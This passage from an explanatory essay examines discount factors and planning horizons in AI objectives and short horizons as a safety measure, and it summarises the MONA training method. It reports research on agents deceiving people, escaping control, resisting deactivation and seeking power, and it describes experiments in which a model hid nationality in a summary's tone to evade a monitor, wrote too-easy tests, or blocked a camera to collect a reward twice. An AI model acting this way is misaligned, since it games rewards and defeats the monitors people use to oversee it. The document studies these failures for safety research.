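He illustrates the problem with forgetting using an agent that can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a γ of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a γ of 0.9. Always playing has a total value of 1.00 and always working 3.00, but playing once and then always working is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. If it resets the weights each day, it repeats the same calculation and always plays, which is the worst of the three plans. If it remembers the first day, it lowers the weight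 on play to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9, and starts working.

The earlier evaluator, which discounts benefits and harms at separate rates, refused a gamble at a delay of twenty years and then accepted it at seven. Under the same method, it would keep its weights from the first date and refuse both times. But a second evaluator with the same values that first considered the gamble at seven years would accept it. Two identical AI systems could therefore disagree about the same decision only because developers switched them on at different times.

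If the weights carry over, the original preferences also determine everything that comes later, even if people change their minds. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the agent gradually forgets the old weights. In an example where the agent slowly comes to value occasional play, one version of this rule scores 3.105 out of a possible 3.20 under the original preferences, yet follows the new ones in the long run.

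### Objectives for values that depend on the horizon

None of these methods will help if the valuation of a single outcome violates utility independence. Developers then have three main options, each with a drawback.

An AI's objective can assign a separate utility to every combination of outcome and horizon, which takes 200 utilities for 20 outcomes at 10 horizons. Under utility independence, 29 numbers would be enough: 20 utilities for immediate outcomes and 9 discount factors. Evidence is also weakest at long horizons, where it is most needed, because nobody has observed the effects of AI over fifty years. If the utilities depend on delay, the AI may reverse its plans as the date of an outcome approaches, unless it keeps track of when it made them.

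Alternatively, they can report the value over several periods separately. For the farm, intensive farming is best over one year, with a total of 151 against 52 for normal farming and 0 for restoring the soil. Over ten years, normal farming is best, with 520 against 385 for intensive farming and 384 for restoring the soil. Over fifty years, restoring the soil is best, with 2,880 against 2,600 for normal farming and 1,425 for intensive farming. A decision-maker can then see how the best option depends on the period, but somebody still has to choose. Standard training requires a single number, and Bowling and colleagues note that an objective with several separate rewards always violates at least one of their axioms.

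The third option is to maximise benefits subject to a limit on lasting harm, such as at most a 1% chance of harm lasting more than ten years. Developers don't need a discount factor for such harms, but they do need to predict them. The limit can also produce strange choices. Suppose plan A has a benefit of 10 and a 0.5% chance of lasting harm, while plan B has a benefit of 20 and a 2% chance. The limit rules out B, so the developer picks A. Now suppose there is an even chance that a regulator will block whichever plan the developer submits. B's chance of causing lasting harm drops to 1%, which is within the limit, and its expected benefit is 10, compared with 5 for A. The developer now submits B, even though the regulator is equally likely to block either plan.

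This reversal violates the independence axiom of expected utility. A strict limit also violates continuity, because no benefit, however large, can justify a chance of harm slightly above 1%. Some people will consider that a fault, while others will see it as the purpose of the limit. For irreversible harms, a limit seems easier to defend than a discount factor chosen for convenience, as long as developers apply it to the plan they would carry out rather than to the odds before the regulator decides.

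### Short horizons as a safety measure

Some safety researchers regard a short horizon as a protection rather than a defect, because an agent that plans far ahead has more reason to acquire power it can use later. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to reveal this. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so. CHAI, the research centre where Cohen works, explains in its summary, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), that developers may have to give an agent the opportunity to bypass human control to find out whether it would. *Position* (2025) proposes basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions that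 an agent takes autonomously.

Suppose an agent can give up 20 units of reward now to gain lasting control of a computer network, which would bring it one extra unit at every later step. The discounted value of the extra units is γ / (1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The agent therefore gains by taking control only with the longer horizon, at γ = 0.99.

If the cost fell from 20 to 5, both agents would gain. A short horizon therefore weakens the incentive without removing it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a similar point about agents that can influence people's preferences. A shorter horizon rules out methods of influence that take too long and leaves less time to recover the cost of the others, but some methods remain. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that agents might tend to accumulate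 short-term power if γ is low and long-term power if γ is near 1.

The mathematical results on long horizons also have limits. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) concludes that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. But it only conjectures about accumulating resources when the discount factor γ is close to 1, and says that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

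Training episodes can limit the horizon too. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a model that cares only about reward within its current episode. If the episode ends before a takeover could pay off, the model has no reason to help with one, and may even gain by reporting other AIs that are planning it. This protection weakens as developers train models on longer tasks. Developers could also undermine it by accident if they change an episode's rewards after it has ended, for example by revising a conversation's ratings a year later, because a model might then care about preventing such changes at any later date.

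The discounting that makes long-term power worthless to a short-sighted agent also gives it little reason to avoid delayed harm. At γ = 0.9, a harm of 1,000 that arrives in 100 steps counts for about 0.03. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that always plans only N steps ahead, so it never develops new capabilities whose benefits would arrive later than that. Because the planning window moves forward with each step, such an agent could also put off a worthwhile repair forever.

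Commercial pressure also works against short horizons. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) expects demand for agents with long-term objectives, for example to run factories, and says that training on tasks with many steps seems likely to produce such agents by default. Short-sighted systems could still handle parts of these tasks while people stay involved. The paper also suggests that short-sightedness may be easier to instil and check than other properties of an objective.

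### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Developers may be able to keep the agent's horizon short and still take distant effects into account. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which is the same as setting γ to 0. That reward has two parts:

reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, who may be a person or a model, estimates numerically how much the action improves future prospects. Suppose an AI system can draft every radiation plan itself, for an immediate reward of 10, or leave some to the staff, for a reward of 6. Without the overseer's estimate, it will draft them all. If the overseer puts the later effects at −12 for the first option and +3 for the second, the rewards become −2 and 9, and the system will leave some plans to the staff.

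This resembles Pitis's result for γ = 0, where an action's reward is its whole long-run value, except that the overseer's estimate replaces the true value. The overseer can discount harms twenty years away at 1%, at 3% or not at all, whatever γ training uses. γ then controls only how far ahead training can find strategies on its own.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They tested it in three artificial settings. In one, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses did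 so only 70% of the time.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor did not detect this. The short-sighted version scored lower, but about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

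In another test, a model wrote test cases and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. A model trained with the short-sighted method earned less reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. In a simple simulated world, agents with longer horizons learned to block a camera so that they could collect a reward twice. However, when the overseer's estimates were noisy, agents in that world needed to look further ahead to do the task well.

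These experiments are small, and two of the three involved only two steps. The method also has inherent limits. An agent can still gain reward through a single bad action, such as flattering a user, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking. The trained model may still have long-term goals, because the method only removes the incentive for them that training would otherwise provide. The agent will also not learn excellent strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, and saw it as preparation for much more capable ones.

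It also conflicts with hindsight feedback. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the simulated result of each summary, the hidden use of nationality returned, because the model again gained from whatever made the result look good. They therefore argue that foresight feedback will be safer for superhuman systems, and that developers should deal with flattery in other ways. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, however, foresight feedback rewarded false claims about televisions.

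Hindsight helps when raters do not know what an answer will lead to, while foresight helps when an agent can produce good-looking results in ways that nobody understands. Overseers who rely on foresight will often be unaware of AI's delayed harms too. One who has never heard of deskilling would approve of a system that drafts every plan. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to be slow and expensive, and suggest that an overseer could even commission a research project before approving an action. Overseers could also study long trials of how AI assistance affects people, as long as the reward for a particular action does not depend on how that action turned out.
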